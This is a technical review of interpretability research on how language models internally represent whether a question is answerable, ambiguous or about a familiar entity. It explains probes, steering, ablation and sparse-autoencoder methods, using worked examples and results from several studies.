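# Internal signals of answerability, ambiguity and entity familiarity in language models

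## The three conditions and how they are looked for inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. Nothing in that procedure makes the model stop when it has no good answer, and it often produces a fluent wrong one. The numbers inside the model can differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't, even when it answers both. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reported an early example of this difference. Later work has looked for such differences under three conditions.

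*Answerability* is whether someone could determine the answer to a question from the text supplied or from what anyone knows. If a user asks a model to find a bridge's cost in a paragraph that gives only its length and opening year, the question is unanswerable. The reason a question can't be answered is its *ground of unanswerability*. A passage may omit a fact, or a problem may omit a quantity. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. In other cases nobody knows the answer, as with whether people invented mathematics or discovered it.

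A question is *ambiguous* when it has several reasonable readings with different answers. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses this example and pairs it with a clear version that asks about the 2006 film.

*Entity familiarity* is whether the model recognises a named person, place or work as one it has learned about. For example, Itai and colleagues ask about a novel that does not exist: "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?"

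Each condition calls for a different honest reply: a statement that the passage does not give the cost, a question about which film the user means, or an admission that the model has no information about such a book. A blanket "I can't answer that" leaves the user unsure whether to find another document, reword the question or check the title.

The conditions also differ in whether they depend on the model, which affects how researchers label their data. They can check whether a passage contains a fact without running a model. Familiarity depends on what a particular model saw in training, so an obscure but real novel may be familiar to one model and not to another. Invented names avoid this problem but make the question unanswerable, because a book that does not exist has no author. A model may recognise a name without knowing the fact in question.

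*Abstention* is any response that doesn't answer the question outright, such as declining, admitting ignorance or asking for clarification. It doesn't include *safety refusals*, in which the model declines because an answer would do harm, though the wording can be much the same.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in turn. Qwen3-4B, the small open model on which Itai and colleagues ran most of their experiments, has 36 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per token. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a *hidden state*, or activation. A twenty-token question therefore produces 720 hidden states in Qwen3-4B, and a researcher must choose which to examine.

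The layers do not overwrite the vectors. They add to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running total the name *residual stream*:

hidden state after layer L = starting vector + everything that layers 1 to L have added

Each layer has two parts that read from this stream and write back to it. Attention heads copy information from one token position to another. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Because the stream has thousands of dimensions, one layer can write information along one direction and a much later layer can read it there with little interference from other information in the stream.

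Most of this research is on models in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at a token can't reflect anything that comes after it. A signal about a name can appear as soon as the name is complete, but a signal about a whole question can appear only once the question is complete. This is why many studies read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

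Marks and Tegmark (2023) showed how to find such places by experiment in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced its hidden states, one position and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. They measured how far each swap pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". The swaps that mattered fell into three clusters: at the city's name, at the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the final position, where the model gives its answer. Marks and Tegmark thought the cluster at the end of the statement held a summary of whether the statement was true, so they looked for a truth direction there.

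### Reading a property off a hidden state

A *linear probe* is the simplest tool. The researcher collects hidden states from questions with known labels, such as answerable and unanswerable, and fits a classifier to them, usually logistic regression. The classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The researcher then tests the classifier on questions that weren't used to fit it. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the chance that the probe gives a random unanswerable question a higher score than a random answerable one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

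A high AUROC shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that neural networks can encode information incidentally, even when it does not help with their task. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear maps often recovered a word's parent category from the hidden states of Qwen3 14B, but the directions they identified only weakly controlled the words the model predicted.

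A *difference-in-means direction* requires no fitting. The researcher averages the hidden states of the examples that have a property and subtracts the average of those that lack it. For example, suppose two unanswerable questions have two-dimensional hidden states (5, 4) and (7, 6), and two answerable ones have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (6, 5) and (2, 2), so the direction is (4, 3).

- The averages are (6, 5) and (2, 2), so the direction is (6, 5) − (2, 2) = (4, 3).
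- Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, v = (0.8, 0.6).
- To project a point onto v, multiply matching coordinates and add. The unanswerable average scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.8 and the answerable average scores 2.8. Halfway between them lies a threshold of 5.3.
- A fifth question with hidden state (5, 3) scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8. That is above 5.3, so the detector marks it unanswerable.

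Logistic regression on the same data may give a different direction, because it is fitted to separate the two classes as well as possible. If an unrelated feature, such as topic, partly overlaps with the property of interest, the fitted weights tilt away from that feature to reduce interference. Marks and Tegmark argue that this tilt helps classification but moves the direction away from the one that represents the property. In their experiments, the two methods classified about equally well, but the difference-in-means directions had more effect on the model's output.

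Both tools require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for, but a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active units from a very large set. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) describes the standard training method, which minimises the error in rebuilding the hidden state plus a penalty on the total activity of the units. The penalty keeps most of them at zero. Each unit is called a *latent*, or feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. They can therefore find a latent that responds to unfamiliar names without training the SAE to detect them, as they would have to train a probe. The labels are guesses, however. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found some latents with wrong automatic labels and others that predicted a dataset's classes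 but had no evident connection to them in meaning.

An *attribution graph* traces how features act on one another during a single response. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the model's MLPs with a sparse network that approximates them, then draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the error left by the approximation. An edge's strength is the source feature's activity times the weight connecting it to the target, so a feature with activity 3 and a weight of 2 contributes 6. The edges entering a feature add up to its total input.

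The graph describes the replacement model, and the real model may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by altering features in the real model. The influence between features in the graphs correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect. Two limitations matter for questions about abstention. The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it cannot explain why an attention head fetched one piece of information rather than another. It also shows only active features. If recognising a name works by suppressing a feature for "can't answer", that feature is missing from the graph, and a researcher has to find it by comparing a famous name with an invented one.

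### Changing a hidden state

To learn whether the model uses a direction, researchers alter the hidden state while the model runs. *Steering* adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + m·v

In the worked example, subtracting 2 units of v from the fifth question moves it from (5, 3) to (3.4, 1.8). Its score falls from 5.8 to 3.8, which is on the answerable side of the threshold. If the model now answers the question instead of declining, the direction has some causal influence on whether the model declines.

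*Ablation* removes the direction altogether by subtracting the hidden state's own projection:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The fifth question becomes (0.36, −0.48), which scores exactly zero. According to *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether it is necessary. Both tests need a comparison with a random direction, since a large enough change in any direction disrupts a model. In that study, ablating the fitted direction removed most of the behaviour but not all of it. This kind of result is common, and it means the model may also produce the behaviour in other ways.

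Successful steering is limited evidence that a model uses a direction when it handles real questions. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved under practical assumptions that steering almost always pushes the residual stream into states that no prompt could produce. A model's behaviour in those states may reveal little about how it handles real questions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a related problem, where an intervention produces the expected effect by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) showed that infinitely many directions can yield equivalent behaviour, so a direction that works need not be the one the model relies on. The evidence for a direction is strongest when the direction separates real questions by the condition being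 studied, removing it changes the model's replies to them, and random directions do neither.

### Surface cues and the controls against them

All of these methods depend on two sets of questions that differ in the property under study. If the sets also differ in wording or topic, a detector can separate them by that *surface cue* alone. In the worked example, if the first coordinate tracked topic and both unanswerable questions were philosophical, the larger component of v = (0.8, 0.6) would reflect their philosophical topic.

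The most direct way to check whether a probe's score could come from question wording is to run a classifier that is given only the words in each question, without hidden states. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, did this on SelfAware, a popular set of unanswerable questions, and reached an AUROC of 0.87. The same method reached only 0.59 on CREPE, where all the questions come from users of one internet forum and some rest on a false assumption. A high probe score on SelfAware is therefore weak evidence of an internal answerability signal.

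Shuffling the labels at random and refitting the probe tests whether the probe succeeds by memorising noise. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts in Medical QA* (2026) reports that shuffling reduced the AUROC of a probe for correct answers from 0.71–0.77 to about 0.49, which rules out that explanation. The drop does not rule out reliance on surface cues, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the wording.

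An older variant assigns each word a random label and measures how well a probe can learn those labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used it to compare probes that identify parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence that the hidden states encode parts of speech. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

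Researchers can also build test questions whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes for the capabilities that a request requires, used 220 such requests. Accuracy fell from 94% to 60% for its Llama probe and from 83% to 39% for a word-based classifier. The probe therefore relied partly on wording but also on other information.

The two questions in a *minimal pair* differ only in the word or phrase that makes one of them unanswerable, so topic and phrasing cancel out when the researcher subtracts the averages. Itai and colleagues found that directions from such pairs steered abstention more strongly than directions from unrelated datasets. Some cues remain. For example, the clear version of the *Casino Royale* question contains a year and the ambiguous one does not, so a probe could learn to detect years. Invented names are harder to control for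 because the strangeness of the name is both the cue and the property being studied.

### Three possible arrangements

If researchers find a direction for each of the three conditions, the directions might all be one signal, a general "cannot answer" that any of the conditions sets off. They might instead be separate signals, each with its own effect on the reply, or the model might have separate detectors that feed a shared decision to decline. Three tests should give different results depending on the arrangement. The first is *probe transfer*, in which the researcher fits a probe on one condition and applies it, unchanged, to another. The second measures the angle between the directions, usually reported as *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The third is steering and ablation.

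| Arrangement | Probe transfer | Angle between directions | Steering and ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | Nearly as good as on the probe's own condition | Small | Removing the direction stops abstention under every condition |
| Separate signals | Near 0.5 | Near 90 degrees | Removing one direction leaves abstention under the other conditions intact |
| Separate detectors, shared decision | Near 0.5 where the detectors sit, higher in later layers where the decision forms | Wide, with a modest common component | Adding any detector's direction raises abstention; removing it affects one condition; removing the shared direction affects all |

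Real results rarely fit neatly into one row. Whether transfer between two datasets is good or poor can depend on whether they share surface cues. A shared decision to decline would also be hard to detect when the model answers anyway, which is the case that interests researchers most, because the model has presumably not made that decision.

The angle between two signal directions is easier to interpret when compared with the angles expected for unrelated signals and for identical ones. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.1 is more than chance would give. Two estimates of the same signal will not have a cosine of exactly 1. When Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, computed a direction twice from two halves of the same dataset, the results were 14 to 29 degrees apart, a cosine of roughly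 0.97 to 0.87.

An intermediate cosine can be read as the fraction that two directions share. If two directions of length one share a component that makes up a fraction f of the squared length of each, and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is f. A cosine of 0.2 would then mean that a fifth of the squared length is shared, and that fifth could still govern behaviour if later layers use only that part.

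The angle between two directions also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but dividing the second coordinate by ten raises their cosine from 0 to 0.98. No scale is obviously right for a hidden state, and a separation that appears under one scaling can disappear under another.

Steering results depend on how the researcher scores the replies. If ambiguity and unfamiliarity have separate signals, adding the ambiguity direction to the model's activations on a clear question should make it ask for clarification, and adding the unfamiliarity direction should make it admit that it doesn't know. *AbstentionBench* defines both replies as abstention, and a researcher who scores them that way would get the same result as if the model made a single shared decision to abstain. Ablation is harder to misread. The researcher removes the ambiguity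 direction and checks whether the model still declines to name the author of *Starlight Reverie*. But this test requires a model that declines such questions before the ablation.

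## Signals that the information needed for an answer is missing

Missing information is the easiest of the three conditions to study because researchers can create it. They can make a question unanswerable without changing its wording by replacing the passage that answers it with a similar one that doesn't. Much of the research on answerability signals uses such replacements, and some studies instead remove a quantity from a mathematics problem.

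### A probe on the first token of the reply

In an early study, Slobodkin and colleagues tested three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters on three sets of questions, each question with an accompanying passage. SQuAD 2.0 pairs Wikipedia paragraphs with questions that look answerable but may not be. Natural Questions consists of real Google queries. To make a query unanswerable, the researchers went to the article that held the answer and chose the closest paragraph in meaning that did not contain it. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers made some unanswerable by replacing one or more of those paragraphs with similar but unhelpful ones.

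They recorded the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reply and fitted logistic regression to 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions from each set. As a baseline, they fitted the same classifier to the initial embedding, a token's starting vector.

F1 measures how well the probe and the model's own replies identify unanswerable questions. It combines precision, the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable, and recall, the share of unanswerable questions that are flagged.

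F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the results, as percentages, for Flan-UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters. The last row, calculated from the mix of questions in each test set, shows the F1 that a detector would get by flagging every question.

| | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies, plain prompt | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
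| Model's replies, prompt with a hint | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
| Probe on the last layer, plain prompt | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |
| Probe on the initial embedding, plain prompt | 39.4 | 42.2 | 15.1 |
| Flagging every question | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

With the plain prompt, Flan-UL2 answered nearly all of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions, but the probe still separated them from the answerable ones fairly well. Since the model rarely wrote "unanswerable", the probe can't have been detecting only that the model was about to write it.

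The embedding baseline is too weak to show much more than this. It scores below flagging every question as unanswerable, and a single token's embedding contains nothing about the question, so it can't show whether the probe depends on surface cues. Flagging every question is a tougher comparison. About 69% of the Natural Questions test items are unanswerable, which makes the probe's 87.3 there less impressive than its 90.4 on SQuAD. As for surface cues, Kamiński and colleagues later found that hidden-state probes beat a word-count classifier by a wide margin on passage-based questions and mathematics problems, but that wording alone separated the classes on questions that nobody can answer.

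The hint in the second row was an instruction such as "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'". It greatly changed the replies but hardly changed the probe's scores for Flan-UL2. The hidden state therefore contained the information under both prompts, and the hint mostly affected whether the model's reply reflected it. The hint also lowered the models' scores on answerable questions by an average of 8.3%.

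Slobodkin and colleagues found further evidence in the replies that the models did not output. In beam search, a model keeps several candidate replies as it writes, then outputs the most probable one. As the researchers widened the beam from one candidate to seven, the final set increasingly often included a reply such as "unanswerable", although the top candidate rarely changed. With three candidates, accepting such a reply from anywhere in the set raised Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD from 50.1 to 65.4.

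To test whether the model uses the signal, they changed the hidden states as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier could recover answerability from them. F1 for Flan-UL2's replies on SQuAD fell from 50.1 to 31.2, and from 65.4 to 32.7 under the more lenient beam-search scoring. Exact answers to answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the erasure was not perfectly selective. They intervened after the last layer, where the model only has to convert the hidden state into a probability for each possible token. The result therefore shows that the choice of the first token depends on the erased distinction, but not that earlier layers detect a missing fact and pass the result on.

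### A direction chosen for its effect on the reply

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked at all the layers and used steering to decide which one to read. They worked with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They added RepLiQA to the three datasets above. People wrote its documents specially for it, and the documents are not on the web, so a model can't answer from memory. For each dataset they used 1,200 questions to find directions, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Their method has four steps.

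1. Compute a difference-in-means direction, unanswerable minus answerable, at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens that follow the user's question. These tokens come after both the passage and the question.
2. Add each candidate direction to the hidden state at its own layer and position while the model reads the validation questions. Record the probability p that the next token is "un", the first piece of "unanswerable". The candidate's score is the average of ln(p / (1 − p)). Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5, for example, raises the score from −2.2 to 0.
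3. Keep the candidate with the highest score. For Llama-3-8B this was at layer 16 of 32 on every dataset, and for Gemma-3-12B it was at layer 26 or 27 of 48.
4. Project the hidden state of each new question onto the chosen direction, and flag the question if the result exceeds a threshold. Lavi and colleagues set the threshold on validation data, as close as they could get to flagging every unanswerable question and no answerable one.

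Every prompt told the model to check whether the passage could answer the question and to reply "unanswerable" if it couldn't. Llama-3-8B still declined only 41.9% of RepLiQA's unanswerable questions, while the direction flagged 96.1% of them. The direction's average recall over the four datasets was 83.6% for Llama and 81.9% for Gemma. A logistic regression classifier in the style of Slobodkin and colleagues did slightly better, at 87.0% and 86.4%. Adding a second direction from another layer and position barely helped, so one direction appears to capture most of what this method can find.

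For the steering test, Lavi and colleagues scaled the direction to length one and added or subtracted up to two units of it. The table shows how often the models abstained at the two extremes, averaged over the datasets.

| | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two units added | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Two units subtracted | 19.4% | 2.0% |

The 95.2% figure is the most informative, because in those cases the models declined to answer even though the passage contained the answer and steering changed neither the passage nor the hidden states at its tokens. The direction therefore affects the decision to abstain regardless of whether the passage contains the answer.

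Adding the direction could cause abstention on answerable questions in two ways. The direction could be the output of a detector, in which case adding it acts as a false alarm that a fact is missing. Or it could be the decision to abstain, which forms after any detection. The selection step favours the second explanation, because it picks the candidate that most increases production of the word "unanswerable", not the one that best separates answerable from unanswerable questions. This ambiguity matters for later work that looks for a component common to several abstention benchmarks.

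The lower row of the table shows that the models still declined unanswerable questions about ten times as often as answerable ones after the direction was subtracted. This suggests that some information about the missing fact reached the reply in some other way. Lavi and colleagues don't report a comparison with random directions.

### Applying the direction to other datasets

Lavi and colleagues claim that their direction's main advantage over the trained classifier is that it works better on datasets it was not derived from. On unseen datasets, the classifier's recall fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points, while the direction's fell by only 7.4. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the classifier trained on MuSiQue detected just 11.4% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions. This fits Marks and Tegmark's argument that fitted weights can tilt away from the direction that represents a property.

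However, a detector can achieve high recall on unanswerable questions simply by flagging too many questions. The table uses the fuller results in Lavi and colleagues' appendix to show how often the direction derived from SQuAD in Llama-3-8B correctly classified answerable and unanswerable questions on the other three datasets. For the last two columns, they refitted the threshold, but not the direction, on labelled validation questions from the new dataset.

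| Tested on | Unanswerable, SQuAD threshold | Answerable, SQuAD threshold | Unanswerable, refitted | Answerable, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepLiQA | 90.5% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Natural Questions | 84.7% | 67.1% | 78.7% | 76.1% |
| MuSiQue | 97.9% | 16.4% | 76.7% | 77.2% |

With the original threshold, the detector flagged almost every MuSiQue question as unanswerable. Its 97.9% recall counts as excellent transfer in the average, although it misclassified five out of six answerable questions. With a refitted threshold, it classified both answerable and unanswerable questions correctly about 77% of the time. So the direction ranked MuSiQue's questions usefully, but the whole dataset's scores had shifted upwards. Across all datasets, refitting the threshold brought directions borrowed from other datasets to within 2.6% of the performance of directions derived from the dataset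 itself.

These results are good evidence that the four datasets share a signal, but weaker evidence that the direction is more accurate than the classifier. Lavi and colleagues refitted the threshold only for the direction, and the classifier might have regained some of its lost accuracy if they had refitted its threshold too. With the original thresholds, the direction was significantly more accurate in 7 of 12 dataset pairings for each model. With refitting, that rose to 11 for Llama and 10 for Gemma.

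In all four datasets, a question is unanswerable when the passage lacks a fact needed to answer it. Lavi and colleagues also tested the directions on questions without a passage, taken from SelfAware, which covers philosophy, matters of opinion and open scientific problems, and from CREPE, the forum questions with false assumptions. With refitted thresholds, F1 scores were 71 to 79 on SelfAware and 59 to 62 on CREPE, compared with 46 to 57 and 36 to 46 without refitting.

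The SelfAware result is the more interesting of the two, but it is hard to interpret because Wagner's word-only classifier also did well on that dataset. A direction derived from passages can't have been fitted to SelfAware's telltale words, though it might respond to a philosophical topic or an unusual style of question. The detector also needs labelled examples of each new kind of question to set its threshold, so it isn't yet a general detector of unanswerability. Later tests across grounds for unanswerability were stricter, and those by Kamiński and colleagues allowed no fitting on the new data.

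Some of the detector's apparent mistakes came from faults in the data. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified questions, 50 from SQuAD and 50 from Natural Questions, and judged that 26 had the wrong label. For example, "Where is the ileum located in the body?" was labeled unanswerable, although the passage described the ileum as the final part of the small intestine. Another 21 had some other problem, such as a grammatical slip or an answer that appeared in the passage without a clear link to the question. The remaining 53 were failures of the direction itself. The detector misclassifies roughly a fifth of the questions in these two datasets, so if 26% of its errors come from wrong labels, those labels would affect about 5% of all the questions. The true rate could be higher, because the check would miss wrong labels that matched the detector's output.

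### Sparse autoencoder latents for answerability

If a model had one general signal for answerability, an SAE might give it a dedicated latent, which should respond both to a missing fact in a paragraph and to a missing variable in an equation. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31.

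They recorded each latent's activity at the last token of 2,000 SQuAD questions and looked for single latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable ones. For each of the best, they fitted a scale and an offset to turn its activity into a prediction. At layer 31 the best latents reached about 80% accuracy on new SQuAD questions, against about 90% for a linear probe on the full hidden state. They then applied both, unchanged, to four other datasets:

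- IDK has short passages in the style of SQuAD. One describes the arrest of a suspect and asks where the arrest took place, which the passage does not mention.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions. Its makers created the unanswerable ones by pairing a question with the passage from a similar question.
- The equations set gives values for two variables and asks for the result of an expression. In the unanswerable version the expression contains a third variable, for example n × t when the problem gives only n and u.
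- The celebrity set mentions a person and asks for their age. The person is either a popular actor, such as Gerard Butler, or a random combination of common names, such as Tania Scott.

Transfer was uneven. At layer 31, several latents and the linear probe did well on the equations. A few latents matched the probe on IDK, and some did well on the celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ. Results were generally worse at layer 20.

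The linear probe was no more stable. When Heindrich and colleagues refitted it on ten random samples of training questions, its accuracy on the other datasets varied widely, even though the fitted directions were similar. Rewording the prompt, by contrast, made little difference on SQuAD.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent for each that was over 80% accurate. At layer 20, however, the good latents for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities were not those that the SQuAD search had found. Combining up to five latents gave higher accuracy than the best single latent on SQuAD, but generally not on the other datasets.

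The model may have several narrow signals for different kinds of unanswerable question. The celebrity results fit this explanation, since that dataset tests entity familiarity more than a missing fact. Heindrich and colleagues suggest instead that SAEs tend to split a complex concept among several latents. In that case, the model could have a single signal that the SAE splits. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that across 113 classification tasks, SAE-based probes gave no consistent benefit over ordinary ones and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data, which is some reason to suspect the SAE.

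The thresholds also complicate the comparison. Heindrich and colleagues measured accuracy with a threshold fitted to SQuAD. By that measure, the direction that Lavi and colleagues took from SQuAD to MuSiQue would have looked almost useless, with an accuracy of about 57%, but a new threshold raised it to 77%. Some of the failures in the SAE study may also be due to the threshold. AUROC, which needs no threshold, would have shown whether the signal was missing or its scale had shifted.

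### Reasoning models and unsolvable mathematics

A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, so it has more chances than other models to detect that something is missing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied five such models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. Most of the problems they used came from SUM, a dataset of competition mathematics problems altered in one of five ways: deleting key information, making that information ambiguous, adding an unrealistic condition, introducing unrelated objects or removing the question itself. SUM therefore includes problems that are unanswerable for reasons other than missing information.

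The prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information or had no solution. The weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, did so on 16.9% of the unsolvable test problems. It gave an answer based on made-up details on 27.8%, and was still reasoning at the 10,000-token limit on the remaining 55.3%. In one case where it reached the limit, the problem used an undefined operation, ⊗. The model wrote that the problem might lack sufficient information, then guessed at the operation's properties. The strongest model, Qwen3-14B, abstained correctly on 54.2% of the unsolvable problems.

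Liu and colleagues first looked in the models' writing for signs that they recognized a problem as unanswerable. They interrupted the reasoning at points such as the word "wait" and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it answered "I don't know" at one or more of these points. Because a model could produce that phrase by chance, they also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the explanations were often correct. But asking this told the model that the problem had a flaw, so the model might have found the flaw only after learning that there was one.

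Liu and colleagues' probe avoids this problem because it reads the models' activations without interrupting their reasoning. Its input is the combined output of a layer's attention heads before it is added to the residual stream. For training, they used 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems and sampled the activations at 1,000 random tokens from the reasoning on each problem. They fitted one linear probe per layer and kept the best. To classify a new problem partway through the reasoning, they averaged the probe's output over all the tokens so far.

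Accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most of the models. Over the full chain, the AUROC on SUM ranged from 0.88 to 0.94. On UMWP, a set of simpler word problems that the probe had not seen in training, it ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

These scores are high, but they measure something different from the earlier probes. Slobodkin and colleagues read a hidden state at the very start of the reply. By the end of a reasoning chain, the model may have written several times that a value is missing, and the probe could be picking up that text. The rise in accuracy is consistent with this. Liu and colleagues do not report how well a classifier performs from the written reasoning alone.

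Two other studies show that a signal can exist before the model writes anything. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, used impossible prompts in mathematics and code, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In models from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated these from answerable prompts before the reply began. Steering along it could raise or lower how often the models recognised the problem as invalid, in proportion to the steering strength. Random directions had no such effect, a control that Lavi and colleagues did not include in their steering experiments.

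But the signal may depend on the type of question. Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, measured how far each prompt's hidden state lay from the average of a set of answerable prompts. This distance distinguished unanswerable mathematics prompts from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84, but gave no reliable signal for factual prompts. The method used no labelled examples of unanswerable prompts, so a probe trained on such examples might find a signal that the distance missed.

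Liu and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning and measured its confidence in "I don't know". This confidence was lower in cases where the model went on to fail than in cases where it eventually abstained. They concluded that models carry on because the tendency to abstain is present but too weak to stop the reasoning. To strengthen it, they ran the probe at the end of each segment of reasoning. When the probe's estimate that the problem was unsolvable passed a threshold, they cut the reasoning short and inserted an instruction to make no assumptions and to write "I don't know" if anything was undefined or missing.

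Correct abstention on SUM rose from 16.9% to 60.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54.2% to 78.2% for Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave the right reason on 53.2% of unsolvable problems, up from 14.4%, so most of its extra abstentions came with the right reason.

The inserted instruction is forceful and could have produced some of this improvement whenever it appeared. Liu and colleagues' tests of other triggers with the same instruction help to show what the probe contributed. On SUM, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's rate of correct abstention was 73.9% when the probe triggered the instruction, but only 41.6% when the trigger was the model's own interim answer of "I don't know". On UMWP, however, Qwen3-8B abstained more often with the interim-answer trigger than with the probe (91.3% against 87.3%), though it was less accurate on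 solvable problems (90.0% against 93.7%).

The instruction mattered more than the early stop. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained correctly on 43.3% of the unsolvable SUM problems without the early stop, but on only 26.1% without the instruction. Without the instruction, the share of made-up answers also rose from its original 27.8% to 33.4%. Some problems on which the model would have run out of tokens now ended in an invented answer.

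## Features that respond to known and unknown entities

When a question comes without a passage, the model relies on what it learned in training, so it matters whether that included the person or thing named. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of this knowledge in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They presented the study at ICLR 2025, and much of the later work on familiarity in open models tests the latents they found or repeats their search.

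### Sorting names by what the model recalls

The entities were basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with roughly 7,500 to 10,900 of each type. For each entity, the model completed sentences about its attributes, such as a film's director or a player's birthplace, and a text-matching program compared the completions with the database. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The rest were discarded.

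The labels therefore hold only for the model that completed the sentences. The unknown entities are also real, so most have ordinary names, which reduces the problem of invented entities having strange-looking names.

The labels measure recall more than recognition. If the model has often seen a name but can't produce any of the listed facts, the name counts as unknown. A model can also guess a city's country from the sound of the city's name, so an unfamiliar city can count as known. Ferrando and colleagues accepted these errors because they wanted a reasonable division of the entities rather than a perfect one.

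### The separation score

They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name, at every layer, and passed it through an SAE trained on that layer. They then scored each latent by how often it was active on each group:

separation score (unknown) = share of unknown entities on which the latent is active − share of known entities on which it is active

The score for known entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. A latent that is active on every unknown entity and no known one has an unknown-entity score of 1, and a latent whose activity doesn't depend on familiarity scores about 0. Neither score measures how strongly a latent is active.

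A latent might score well by responding only to obscure athletes. To find latents that generalize across entity types, Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for each type and ranked latents by their lowest score. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two latents. Each cell gives the share of unknown entities on which the latent is active, minus the share of known entities on which it is active.

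| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Latent B | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 | 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 | 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Latent A has the better average, but latent B ranks higher because it works on all four types. Latents active on more than 2% of random tokens were also excluded, since they respond to much besides names.

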